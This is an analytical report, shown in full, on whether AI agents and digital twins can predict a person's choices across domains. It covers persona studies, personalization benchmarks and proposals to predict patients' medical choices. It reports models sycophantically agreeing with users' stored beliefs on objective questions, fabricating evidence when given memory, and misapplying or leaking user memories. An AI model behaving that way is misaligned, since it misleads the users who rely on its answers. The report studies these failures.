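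These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem. People's answers contain noise that is mostly absent from a language model's, so a twin's answers would still differ from the person's even if the twin were right about the person's settled view. When people answered Toubia and colleagues' original tasks twice, their two sets of answers differed by 0.183 on average.

Reduced variation is also a problem for some purposes but not others. A researcher who wants a simulated population needs the twins to disagree as much as people do. For forecasting one person, the earlier algebra supports shrinking predictions toward the average. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error would vary a fifth as much as people's answers. Making the twins more varied would help an agent only if the added differences matched real differences between people.

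The other two distortions shift answers in a particular direction. Under ideological bias, Peng and colleagues report that twins described others as fair and trustworthy more often than people did, and gave answers more favorable to paying taxes for healthcare. Twins also rated online advertising based on personal data as less intrusive and algorithms in hiring as less objectionable. Such an error shifts everyone's forecast the same way, so it can leave the correlation unchanged and still lead an agent to the wrong action.

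Toubia and colleagues had already asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10% chance of killing those it affects. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of their twins did, so the twins must have been wrong about at least 41% of participants. The twins also judged a doctor's decision to operate more favourably than people did. Toubia and colleagues suggest testing whether language models generally trust doctors more than people do. If they do, a twin might predict that Ruth would accept an operation that she would refuse.

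The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. Of Toubia and colleagues' twins, 98.8% correctly gave the number of African countries in the United Nations. In a guessing task, every twin chose the best strategy, while only about 30% of people did. Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in their new studies, with one exception. People often stay with the default option, and the twins did so in a classic experiment on defaults, probably because they were repeating the published result, but not in a new version. Scores on famous experiments may therefore overstate how well a twin predicts a person's choices in situations that no one has studied.

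Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests with their own twins. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched the person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time, so they were no longer closer to the generic answer. They also matched the person slightly more often than they matched a demographic stereotype, and they showed almost no political lean. But the extra data did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games. The improvement may come partly from the newer language model and partly from the easier test, since the survey questions resembled the twins' records much more than most of the Columbia questions did.

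### How far these studies test transfer

The Columbia study found some transfer, since adding the 486 other answers to demographics raised the average correlation on new subjects. Squaring the two correlations suggests that the variance explained in people's answers rose from roughly 2% to 4%.

The study's prediction task is easier than an agent's. The source records and the target judgments are both survey answers, so habits of answering can carry over. Some subjects also overlap, since the 500 questions cover personality and economic preferences, and some of the new studies involve personality scales and economic choices. Peng and colleagues compared results by the subject of the new question but not by its distance from the old ones, so their averages mix near and far transfer. The source questions were also deliberately broad. Ruth's agent has two years of purchases, a calendar and film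 choices, which cover far less of her life than 500 questions about her character, abilities and attitudes.

An agent may also have some advantages. It has records of what a person did over a long period, and Park and colleagues suggest that adding observed behaviour might improve predictions where self-reports failed. They cite work in which a model accurately predicted a person's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, but later behaviour at the same computer is close to the source domain. Park and colleagues are pessimistic about using narrow records to predict across subjects, and say that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting to answer questions about exercise and fitness.

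The outcomes in the Columbia study were also mostly opinions and stated intentions, not choices with lasting consequences. A survey answer can still be evidence of what Ruth would approve on reflection, which is what an agent has to predict. But few people had reason to think hard about their answers. A considered decision about surgery might depend more on stable values than a quick answer about a news article does, or it might depend on what the doctor said that morning.

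### A consistent persona and a consistent person

A developer who has none of Ruth's medical judgments might instead check whether her twin answers consistently. Suppose the twin chooses the lower deductible, prefers physiotherapy and declines the weekend, and explains each time that Ruth is cautious. This shows that the language model applies its description of Ruth in the same way in all three domains, but only Ruth's own judgments can show whether she is equally cautious in each.

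Language models have not always played a persona consistently. In a 2024 study, Grgur Kovač and others gave models various personas, had them hold simulated conversations on different topics, and measured the values they expressed. The personas' ranking on those values was not very stable from one topic to another, and it became less stable as the conversations grew longer. In 2025, Pengrui Han and others found that assigning a persona changed how models described their own personality but had little or no consistent effect on what they did in behavioural tasks. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, and newer ones may hold a persona better.

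A model that maintains a persona well can still make the person's attitudes too consistent, because real people's attitudes are only loosely connected. Park and colleagues measured how strongly answers to different survey questions were correlated among people and among their digital twins.

| Measure | Twins with demographics | Twins with interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of the correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
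| Share of all variation that lies along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of the correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Twins given only demographics were about three times as coherent as people on the first two measures. Such a twin of a conservative tended to give the conservative answer to every question, while actual conservatives disagreed with each other and with their party on many questions. Twins given richer records were still too coherent, though the difference from people was about 60% smaller.

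The earlier formula for carrying a score into a new domain shows how this excess coherence can cause negative transfer. Suppose that two answers have a true correlation of 0.12, but a model predicts one from the other as if the correlation were 0.36. With both answers in standard deviations from the average, its expected squared error is

1 − 2 × 0.36 × 0.12 + 0.36² = 1.04,

which is slightly worse than assuming that everyone is average. With a multiplier of 0.21, the error is 0.99, slightly better than the average and close to the best possible value. A twin does not compute its answers from a single earlier answer in this way, but the example shows that overstating the links between domains can cancel the benefit of using them.

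For one person, the errors can be much larger. Suppose Ruth is two standard deviations more cautious than average about insurance, average about surgery, and one standard deviation bolder than average about weekends with strangers. A twin that predicts she is two standard deviations more cautious than average in every domain has squared errors of 0, 4 and 9, an average of 4.3. Predicting that she is average in every domain gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 1, an average of 1.7. The twin would still pass any test of consistency, and it might convince a friend who knew only about her insurance choices.

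Asking the twin more questions would not reveal the mistake, since each answer would rest on the same assumption about her. A developer also cannot use a population of twins to learn how strongly caution about money relates to caution about health in real people. The developer could generate enough twins to estimate the relationship precisely, but the estimate would describe how the language model represents people and would probably be too high.

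## Whether language model agents apply a preference in the right domain

A digital twin answers each question with a person's whole record in its prompt. An agent that acts for someone must also decide which stored preferences apply to the task. Suppose Ruth buys refundable tickets because she hates commitments she cannot undo. An agent that overlooks this when it prepares treatment options for her knee misses a preference that carries over. Suppose she also likes the agent to joke with her. Putting jokes in a letter to her insurer would be misapplication, which means using a stored preference in a domain where the person would not want it used.

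Several research groups published tests of these failures in 2026. Nearly all the tests use invented users, so the designers decided where each preference should apply, or used a language model to decide.

### Personality traits as a bridge

In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can use personality traits to connect preferences in different domains. They used the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious). Each preference and possible answer received a score from 1 to 7 on every trait, with scores above 4 counting as high and below 4 as low.

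For four of the traits, the researchers assumed that people choose things that resemble them, so an organized person prefers structured tools. They treated neuroticism differently because anxious people look for safety, not more anxiety. In their example, an anxious traveller should prefer a three-hour layover to a 45-minute one, while a calm traveller should accept the risk of the shorter layover.

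Each question has four possible answers, and the model first reads five preferences from other domains, none of which settles the question. These preferences express various traits in the mixed condition, and all express the same trait as the correct answer in the matched condition. Another condition adds two mismatched preferences to the five matched ones. Zhao and colleagues ran the test on PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 invented preferences, and on 1,200 new ones written to cover the high and low ends of each trait evenly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for the new dataset come from Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

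| Preferences in the prompt | Existing benchmark | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 25.8 |
| Five, mixed traits | 67.5 | 29.3 |
| Five, matching trait | 82.5 | 63.0 |
| Five matching and two mismatched | 72.9 | 61.8 |

On the existing benchmark, mixed preferences added 21 points and matching the trait added another 15, although Zhao and colleagues call the benefit of mixed preferences slight. Preferences of any kind may have made the model less likely to pick a generic answer. The new dataset is a cleaner test, because a model given no preferences could only guess. There, mixed preferences added less than 4 points and matched ones added 37. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 99% of the questions correctly when given matched preferences.

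A real agent's records have no trait labels, so it would have to find the matching preferences itself. Ordinary retrieval looks for records on the same topic as the request. Zhao and colleagues describe someone who likes new experiences, dislikes small talk and finds parties draining, but who once mentioned a rooftop mixer. Asked for a Saturday activity, an agent that matches topics may suggest the mixer. With ordinary retrieval, accuracy on the new dataset was only 30%. Training the retriever to treat preferences that express the same trait as similar raised accuracy to 43%, still 20 points below the result when the researchers chose the matching preferences themselves. A longer history did not help either. In one test, increasing the number of mixed preferences from 5 to 25 lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 59.5%.

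Gemma did badly when it saw labels for a person's traits instead of their preferences, with an accuracy of 38%. It chose correctly every time for users high in openness and never for users low in extraversion. When it inferred traits from preferences, it recognized all the high traits but no more than 40% of cases for any low trait. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to avoid unflattering descriptions of people. An agent with this bias might describe Ruth as outgoing, although she keeps most weeknights free, and accept the weekend invitation for her.

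### Preferences written as rules

An agent can also ask its user about preferences and store the answers as general rules. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that does this. CLIPR reads sample requests, such as one for a drink to go with a sandwich, and looks for features that distinguish the acceptable options, such as temperature or sweetness. It asks the user about the features the conversation hasn't settled, then writes a short numbered list of rules. If its choices later go unusually badly, it can ask another question and revise the list. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on past decisions.

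On three sets of ambiguous requests, CLIPR picked the preferred option 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% for a language model with no information about the user. The user feedback in those tests came from the answer key, but CLIPR also did better than the alternatives in a study with 30 people. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that CLIPR's rules worked in unfamiliar scenarios and that other language models could use them unchanged.

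Their examples concern drinks and snacks, which are much closer domains than Ruth's shopping and her knee, but a rule can still be broader than the evidence for it. In one excerpt, the agent asked whether the user preferred cold or hot drinks with a meal. The user answered "Cold, always," and the agent wrote a rule to serve all drinks cold. That may be what the user meant, or the user may still want hot coffee at breakfast. Because the rule is written down, the user can at least see how far the agent has extended the answer and correct the rule.

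### Memories that leak into other domains

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models show cross-domain leakage, meaning that they use memories unrelated to the request. Each of 200 test items pairs a request with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, some from unrelated domains. In a similar example invented for this report, the memories might record that Ruth struggled at school, and she might ask how physiotherapy works. An answer that kept returning to her school days would count as leakage.

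Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of memory, with 3 or more counting as a failure. Each tested model answered every item three times and failed the item if any of the three answers failed. A separate set of 100 items checked whether models used relevant memories, since a model could avoid these failures by ignoring all its memories. The table gives failure rates for 6 of the 18 models.

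| Model | Leaked unrelated memories (%) | Failed to use all relevant memories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 86 | 5 |

The median leakage rate of 53% is not an estimate of how often assistants misuse memory in ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues generated the items with an automated search that favoured combinations of memories and requests likely to make models fail. Counting an item as failed if any of its three answers fails also raises the rate. If a model fails 53% of items, between 22% and 53% of its individual answers fail. The lower figure applies if every item is equally hard, because 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ is about 0.53. The higher figure applies if a model that fails an item once fails it every time.

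Leakage was worst from memories of education and formative experiences into questions about health, with a failure rate of 61%. Models often connected the two domains through a broad theme. They also sometimes assumed that a third person in the request shared the user's characteristics. When the researchers gave each request a random set of memories from another item, failures were 2 to 12 times less frequent. So models tended to leak memories that seemed to have something in common with the request. An agent would look for the same kind of connection to find a preference that does carry over.

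Another 200 items tested whether stored beliefs made models agree with the user on questions that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was about 97%. An agent with this fault might learn that Ruth dreads operations and then understate the evidence in favour of surgery.

### Jokes for the loan officer

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looks at preferences about how an agent writes on a user's behalf. Each of 10 invented users has about 152 stored facts and preferences. Five of these are preferences about writing, such as a role to play, a tone, a format, the use of emojis or a nickname. The model must write for each user in 39 formal situations, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to an official. In one failure, a user who likes a comedian's perspective needs to explain his rental history to a tenant screening company, and the model describes that history as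 "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". Another model opens a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

Some preferences suit a formal letter; bold formatting, for instance, may help an official find the important figures. The answer key therefore records, for each of 1,950 combinations of user, situation and preference, whether the model should apply the preference. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that it applied. A model that ignored its memory would score zero on both.

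Yoon and colleagues report that models which follow preferences more closely also over-apply them, but the evidence from their ten models is weak. Five of the models applied between 87% and 89% of suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. The two published rates have a correlation of about 0.49 across all ten models, but only about 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small, old model that applied few preferences, suitable or not. In *PersistBench*, models that used relevant memories more reliably also tended to leak more, but the correlation between the two failure rates was only −0.38, which could easily be chance with 18 models.

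Comparisons within a model support the claim better. When Yoon and colleagues turned on explicit reasoning in two families of models, the models applied more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences. The researchers suggest that reasoning led the models to treat each stored preference as another instruction to carry out.

But models can follow preferences while over-applying them less. Yoon and colleagues added an instruction to include preferences that suited the task and leave out the rest. The table shows the instruction's effect on four models, in percent.

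| Model | Misapplied | Misapplied with instruction | Suitable ones applied | Suitable ones applied with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 12.8 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 14.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 21.5 | 87.3 | 86.6 |

Gemini's misapplication rate fell by 74 points, while the rate at which it applied suitable preferences fell by only 4. It could evidently recognize most of the unsuitable preferences but had not done so without the instruction. But the letters in this test are easy cases, since few people would want emojis in a message to a loan officer. Yoon and colleagues left out situations where opinions might differ, such as a negotiation with a former partner. Ruth's reply to her friend would be closer to those situations.

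### The same preference in two situations

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on a harder distinction. Each of its 1,227 pairs places the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one. For instance, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In one version the user has plenty of credit on a wristband, and in the other only enough for the self-serve urn.

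When the models chose from four written replies, seven of the eight were right about both situations in 54% to 66% of pairs. All eight did much worse when they wrote their own answers. Both answers were appropriate in 4% to 18% of pairs, and the models followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply for the low-credit version of the coffee question, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

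Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stored preference as a requirement and try to satisfy it before checking whether it applies. The list of replies may help by showing that the preference can be set aside. A stricter instruction reduced the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times. The share fell from 71% to 54%, a smaller improvement than most of those in Yoon and colleagues' formal letters. The written-answer scores leave out replies that offered one option that followed the preference and one that didn't, such as a suggestion for eating alone and another for eating with company. Such a reply might be useful in a conversation, but an agent placing an order has to pick one option.

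### Dividing memory by domain

If memories leak between domains, a developer can try to keep the domains apart. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version of this on seven models, using the items from *PersistBench*. Assistants often receive memories as one plain list. The researchers instead had a language model sort the same memories under headings such as health, finance, employment and housing, without removing any.

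With eleven fixed headings, leakage fell in six of the seven models, by an average of 5.7 percentage points across all seven. When the sorting model could add its own headings, such as one for family, leakage fell in all seven, by an average of 8.8 points from a starting rate of about 56%. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest reduction, from 69% to 55%. Dividing the headings into subheadings reduced leakage less, by an average of 4.2 points.

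The headings did little harm to the use of relevant memories. Models failed to use them fully in 23.3% of items with a plain list, 24.4% with fixed headings and 20.7% with flexible ones. Withholding memories had a much larger effect on both leakage and the use of relevant memories. When Hannoon and colleagues showed the models only memories worded similarly enough to the request, leakage fell to 24%, but failures to use relevant memories rose to 71%.

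Headings are an easy improvement, but leakage still occurred on nearly half of these deliberately difficult items. The lists tested had at most 16 memories, while an agent that has read two years of Ruth's records could have hundreds. Hannoon and colleagues also found that headings worked less well when a memory belonged to several domains or the sorting model put it in the wrong one.

Memories that belong to several domains matter most for transfer. The memory of Ruth's refundable tickets would go under travel, and a heading that made the model less likely to use it for her knee could make the prediction worse. The test could not detect this problem, because its items on relevant memories did not separately measure preferences that had to cross from one domain to another. A stricter separation, like the one OpenAI first used for health information in ChatGPT and later relaxed, could block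 such preferences entirely. Dividing memories by domain also would not help with the coffee order, because the preference and the request are both about coffee.

### Who decides the right answer

A high score on these benchmarks shows that a model draws the inferences the designers expected, but a real person might disagree with those inferences. For example, a designer could reasonably infer that someone who likes to study at their own pace would prefer a self-guided tour, but that person may enjoy a guide's company on holiday.

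The trait-matched questions in *PACIFIC* have this problem in its purest form. The five preferences and the correct answer all express the same trait, so each invented user is as anxious or as organized in the new domain as in the old ones. As the evidence on personality shows, real people are much less consistent. Let *s* be the share of questions on which an agent gives the answer in the key, and let *q* be the share on which a real person agrees with the key. For choices between two options, if the agent's mistakes have nothing to do with the person's disagreements with the key, the agent is right about the person with probability

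s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q).

If *q* is 0.62, the limit in the earlier calculation from Newcomb's summer camp, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark predicts the person correctly 57% of the time, and one that scores 99% does so 61% or 62% of the time. A gain of 19 points on the benchmark therefore improves predictions of the person by only 4 or 5 points. If *q* were below 0.5, agents with higher scores would predict the person less accurately.

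Zhao and colleagues checked their dataset with 15 people, who first took a personality test. Each person then saw 25 questions that matched their own strongest trait, each with a stated preference, and picked the answer that best fitted that preference. Their picks matched the answer key 78% of the time. In a further check, they were asked whether they preferred the keyed answer to the other three, and said yes 91% of the time.

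These results suggest that the questions make sense and that people with a trait find the keyed answers appealing. But neither check tested transfer, because the participants knew the relevant preference, whereas the models had to infer it from other domains. The participants also saw only questions selected for their strongest trait.

The same objection applies to misapplication. Three of the researchers behind *BenchPreS* wrote its answer key independently and kept only the cases on which they all agreed. Their judgments are probably reliable for letters to tax officials. The judgment about the coffee order in *PairPref* is more doubtful. According to its key, a user who can afford only coffee from the urn should set the preference aside, so Claude Opus 5 was wrong to suggest another shop. But someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait. In a sample of 200 pairs, two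 annotators agreed on 99% of judgments about when a preference applied. This shows that the situations are clear to readers, but not that the users they describe would agree.

Real records avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues used Amazon purchase histories in place of scripted users, but those cover only products. For *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) had two real users judge where their own preferences should carry over. Both had used an AI reading assistant for three months, and their preferences concerned how they wanted research done. One of them, for instance, told the assistant to analyse a product by who uses it and how, not by market share, and six weeks later asked about a different product without repeating the instruction. The users approved 66 such cases, in which a preference from one conversation should improve the answer to a later task.

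A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, giving 1 if the preference had only a superficial effect and 2 if it changed the substance. The average score of three models rose by 0.20 points when they were given the earlier conversation, and by 0.24 when they were given a summary of the preference and told to apply it. All three models scored lower when told to apply the preference only if relevant than when told to apply it unconditionally, even though the users wanted it applied every time. An instruction that prevents an agent from misapplying preferences can therefore also make it miss preferences that carry over.

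Memory also raised the share of answers with fabricated evidence from about 6% to 10%, both with the full conversation and with the summary. In Yang and Liu's examples, the model supplied the kind of specific evidence the user liked to see, but nothing in the materials for the new task supported it. Such an answer can seem to follow the user's preferences more closely while being less useful to them.

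The study is small, and one of its two users is also an author. All its tasks involve research and decisions at work, so they are similar to one another. Because the users wanted the preference applied in every case, the study cannot measure whether agents apply a preference where they shouldn't. That would require tasks in which the same users said that one of their preferences should not apply.

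## Whether everyday records can predict a person's medical choices

The preferences in Yang and Liu's study all concerned work. Researchers in medical ethics have proposed a much wider transfer, in which preferences inferred from a person's emails and purchases would inform the decision whether to keep that person alive.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Lack of oxygen damages her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, dependent on tube feeding. Her doctors ask her family whether to continue it. S left no advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have chosen.

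Most people never write an advance directive, so doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative. In many countries the surrogate must use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would decide if able, and a moral claim, that doctors should act on the answer. Only the factual question calls for a prediction. Unlike Ruth, who can answer her agent's questions about her knee, S cannot be asked.

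### How well relatives predict

Researchers cannot ask unconscious patients what they want, so they test surrogates on imagined cases. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes the usual method. A patient reads, for example, that a stroke has left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine, and says whether they would want certain treatments. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answers.

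Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed treatment. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, so the 68% figure may not apply to a choice like Ruth's.

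*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists agreement rates from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. One of its studies, from 1994, linked prior discussion to higher accuracy, but it had only 50 pairs. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), talking about end-of-life care seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Agreement rates also need to be compared with a baseline. In a 2013 study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates were asked about four choices, and the surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 76.5% of the time overall. The table compares their accuracy on three of the choices with the accuracy of always predicting the patients' most common answer.

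| Choice | Surrogates | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| An operation to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A place in a standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Someone who had never met the patients, but knew what most people choose, would have done better than their surrogates. The study also calculated kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

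kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the first choice, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes to the drug. At those rates, unrelated answers would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The observed agreement was 96.0%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For the fourth choice, about a different kind of trial, kappa was −0.02, no better than chance.

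Some of relatives' mistakes come from focusing on what would be good for the patient rather than what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly educated white women in the United States, thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences. A program that considered only the patient's preferences might do better with the same knowledge.

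### A predictor built from population data

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a program in 2014 and called it the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, a large survey would record people's health, values, experiences and characteristics such as age, religion and education, along with the treatments they would want in hypothetical cases. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

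When it uses only demographics, this predictor is what earlier sections called a baseline. Its accuracy depends on how far people with the same characteristics agree. If group *g* makes up a share w_g of patients, and a fraction p_g of the group would want a treatment, then predicting each group's majority choice is right for a share

Σ_g w_g × max(p_g, 1 − p_g).

Suppose half of patients are over 60, and 80% of them would refuse tube feeding, compared with 60% of younger patients. A predictor that uses age would forecast refusal for everyone and be right 70% of the time, the same as if it ignored age. If only 40% of younger patients would refuse, it would forecast refusal for older patients and acceptance for younger ones, and using age would raise its accuracy from 60% to 70%.

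Earp and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of predictor might well be more accurate than most relatives about a patient's medical choices. Critics replied that it would still base the patient's treatment on other people's preferences.

### The step that assumes transfer

Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. Most digital twins work from a record in the prompt, but developers would build a P4 by fine-tuning a language model, or continuing its training, on texts by or about one person. Those texts might include emails, social media posts, purchase and browsing histories, medical records, answers to questions about treatment, and the results of exercises in which the person trades one outcome against another. Developers could give medical records more weight by training the model on them more times than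 on purchase histories.

Several of these sources involve no transfer. If S had once answered a questionnaire about tube feeding, a P4 that used her answers would be working within the target domain. It would need transfer if it had to rely on her shopping records, or on emails that never mention treatment.

Earp and colleagues argue by analogy that language models should be able to predict medical preferences if given good and relevant data, since these models can already predict people's film ratings and survey answers. They admit that getting from films to life-or-death decisions is "no small leap", and call the claim a key assumption that future work must confirm.

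The analogy covers two kinds of transfer. A language model's skill may transfer, so that a model that can learn someone's taste in films from examples can also learn their medical preferences from examples. Or the person's preferences may transfer, so that what S watched and bought reveals what she would accept in hospital. Predicting survey answers from other survey answers is evidence for the first kind at most, but a P4 that predicts S's medical choices from her purchases relies on both.

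In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) again assume that language models' ability to infer values and predict responses would transfer to medicine, which they consider a reasonable expectation pending further research. They cite Park and colleagues' interview-based twins as support, but those twins predicted survey answers, and the interviews had already supplied some of those answers.

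The 2024 proposal also claims that a P4, unlike the population predictor, would not need the patient to resemble anyone else. This is plausible if the patient wrote about treatment. Otherwise, a P4 would still depend on data from other people, because the link between the patient's purchases and a choice about tube feeding would have to come from the language model's original training data.

### Records that never mention treatment

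In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin rejects the argument that language models should be able to predict medical preferences because they are built to make predictions. Climate models also make predictions, but no amount of data would make them useful for predicting medical preferences. The comparison is a little unfair, since people have written a great deal about illness and dying, and much of it is in language models' training data. But Sharadin is right that a model's success at one kind of prediction doesn't show that it will succeed at another.

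Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma. If a patient's records contain relevant statements, the family and doctors should read those statements themselves. If they contain none, the P4 will still produce an answer, probably in the patient's own style, and nobody will be able to tell it is a guess.

The first half of the dilemma is persuasive. In an example from the 2026 paper, John emails Jack that he is sad Jack's father can't communicate after a stroke, and that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. The email is an everyday record, but it is about treatment, so using it to predict John's medical choices is not transfer from another domain. His family would learn more from the email than from a forecast based on it, because they could see when he wrote it and to whom. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that finds such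 passages and shows them word for word, with their date and source.

Marchegiani imagines a language model that has learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. She doubts that such correlations are reliable and adds that even a correct forecast would rest on patterns in the population, not on the patient's values. The second point is an objection to using the forecast to justify a decision. If the correlation were real and added something to demographics, the patient's film choices would still improve the prediction. Many weak clues might also be useful together, even if no single passage in the records would reveal as much.

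Evidence from people gives little reason to expect that everyday records can predict a person's medical choices. Spouses have usually seen far more of a patient's daily life than any purchase history contains, yet they still predict the patient's choices poorly. The 2019 study of life stories concluded that knowing how someone has lived is not enough to predict their choices at the end of life. Predicting from a person's life history is the closest human equivalent to a P4 that works from everyday records, although a computer might find patterns that people miss.

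Other critics worry that social media posts show only how people want to be seen. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, and that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss treatment with a doctor. Both points are fair, but even an honest post about a holiday may not show whether the person would want tube feeding.

### A correct answer without the patient's reasons

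Some critics would object to a P4 even if it were always right. According to Earp and colleagues, the philosopher Stephen John holds that a decision made for a patient should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have considered. Earp and colleagues reply with the example of a relative who remembers what the patient wanted but not why. They argue that few people would think this relative had failed to respect the patient, and that many patients cannot explain their own preferences.

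This reply works when someone knows what the patient wanted in the current situation. The 2026 paper gives the example of a grandfather with a preference about whether to be treated if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. Suppose he would refuse treatment in that coma, but he is instead awake, paralysed and able to talk. His stated wish doesn't cover this case. He might now accept treatment if what he feared was losing his mind, but still refuse it if he feared depending on his children. Reasons therefore matter for accuracy too, just as Ruth's reason for buying refundable tickets determined whether they were evidence about her knee.

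Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could state its reasons, for example by citing John's email, and that the family could then judge them. The family could easily check an email, but a reason that cites no record is harder to check because, as Marchegiani notes, the output alone does not show whether it came from the patient's data or from the original language model.

### Preferences that change with illness

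Most of a person's everyday records date from when they were well. Someone who has said for years that she could never live with a feeding tube may accept one when the alternative is death, or may find after a few months that it bothers her less than she expected. A model based on records from her healthy years could then predict the wrong choice with high confidence.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) summarizes a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim. The review found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time and through changes in health, but about 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to foresee.

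Changes on this scale would limit any predictor. Suppose that each yes-or-no answer had a 30% chance of changing before the decision arose. A perfect record of a patient's earlier answers would then be right about the later ones only 70% of the time. A predictor that matched the earlier answers 70% of the time would match the later ones

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58,

or 58% of the time, if its mistakes had nothing to do with who changed. This is probably too pessimistic, because the 30% counts patients, and a patient who changes one answer may keep the others.

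Earp and colleagues reply that relatives and advance directives have the same problem, and that a P4 could include material from the patient's last few weeks. Recent material would help if it showed how the patient was responding to the illness, but recent grocery orders probably would not help.

They also describe how researchers could test for such changes by following people who are likely to lose the ability to decide, asking them what they want shortly beforehand, and asking again if they recover. Even this would leave some doubt, since a person's answer after recovery may differ from what they would have said before the illness.

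### Tests on treatment choices

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues published the first working population predictor based on machine learning. It predicted whether Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues ran two studies testing GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on choices between medical options. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) used donor kidneys that differed in waiting time and in how long they would work. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on the related moral question of which of two patients should receive a kidney.

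| Study | Information about each person | People | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | Survey answers | 1,811 survey participants | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 28 choices in the same task | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 1 to 5 choices in the same task | 605 synthetic patients | 75.5% to 80.0% |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | 20 choices in the same task | Survey respondents | Little or no gain for language models, 82.4% for a small neural network |

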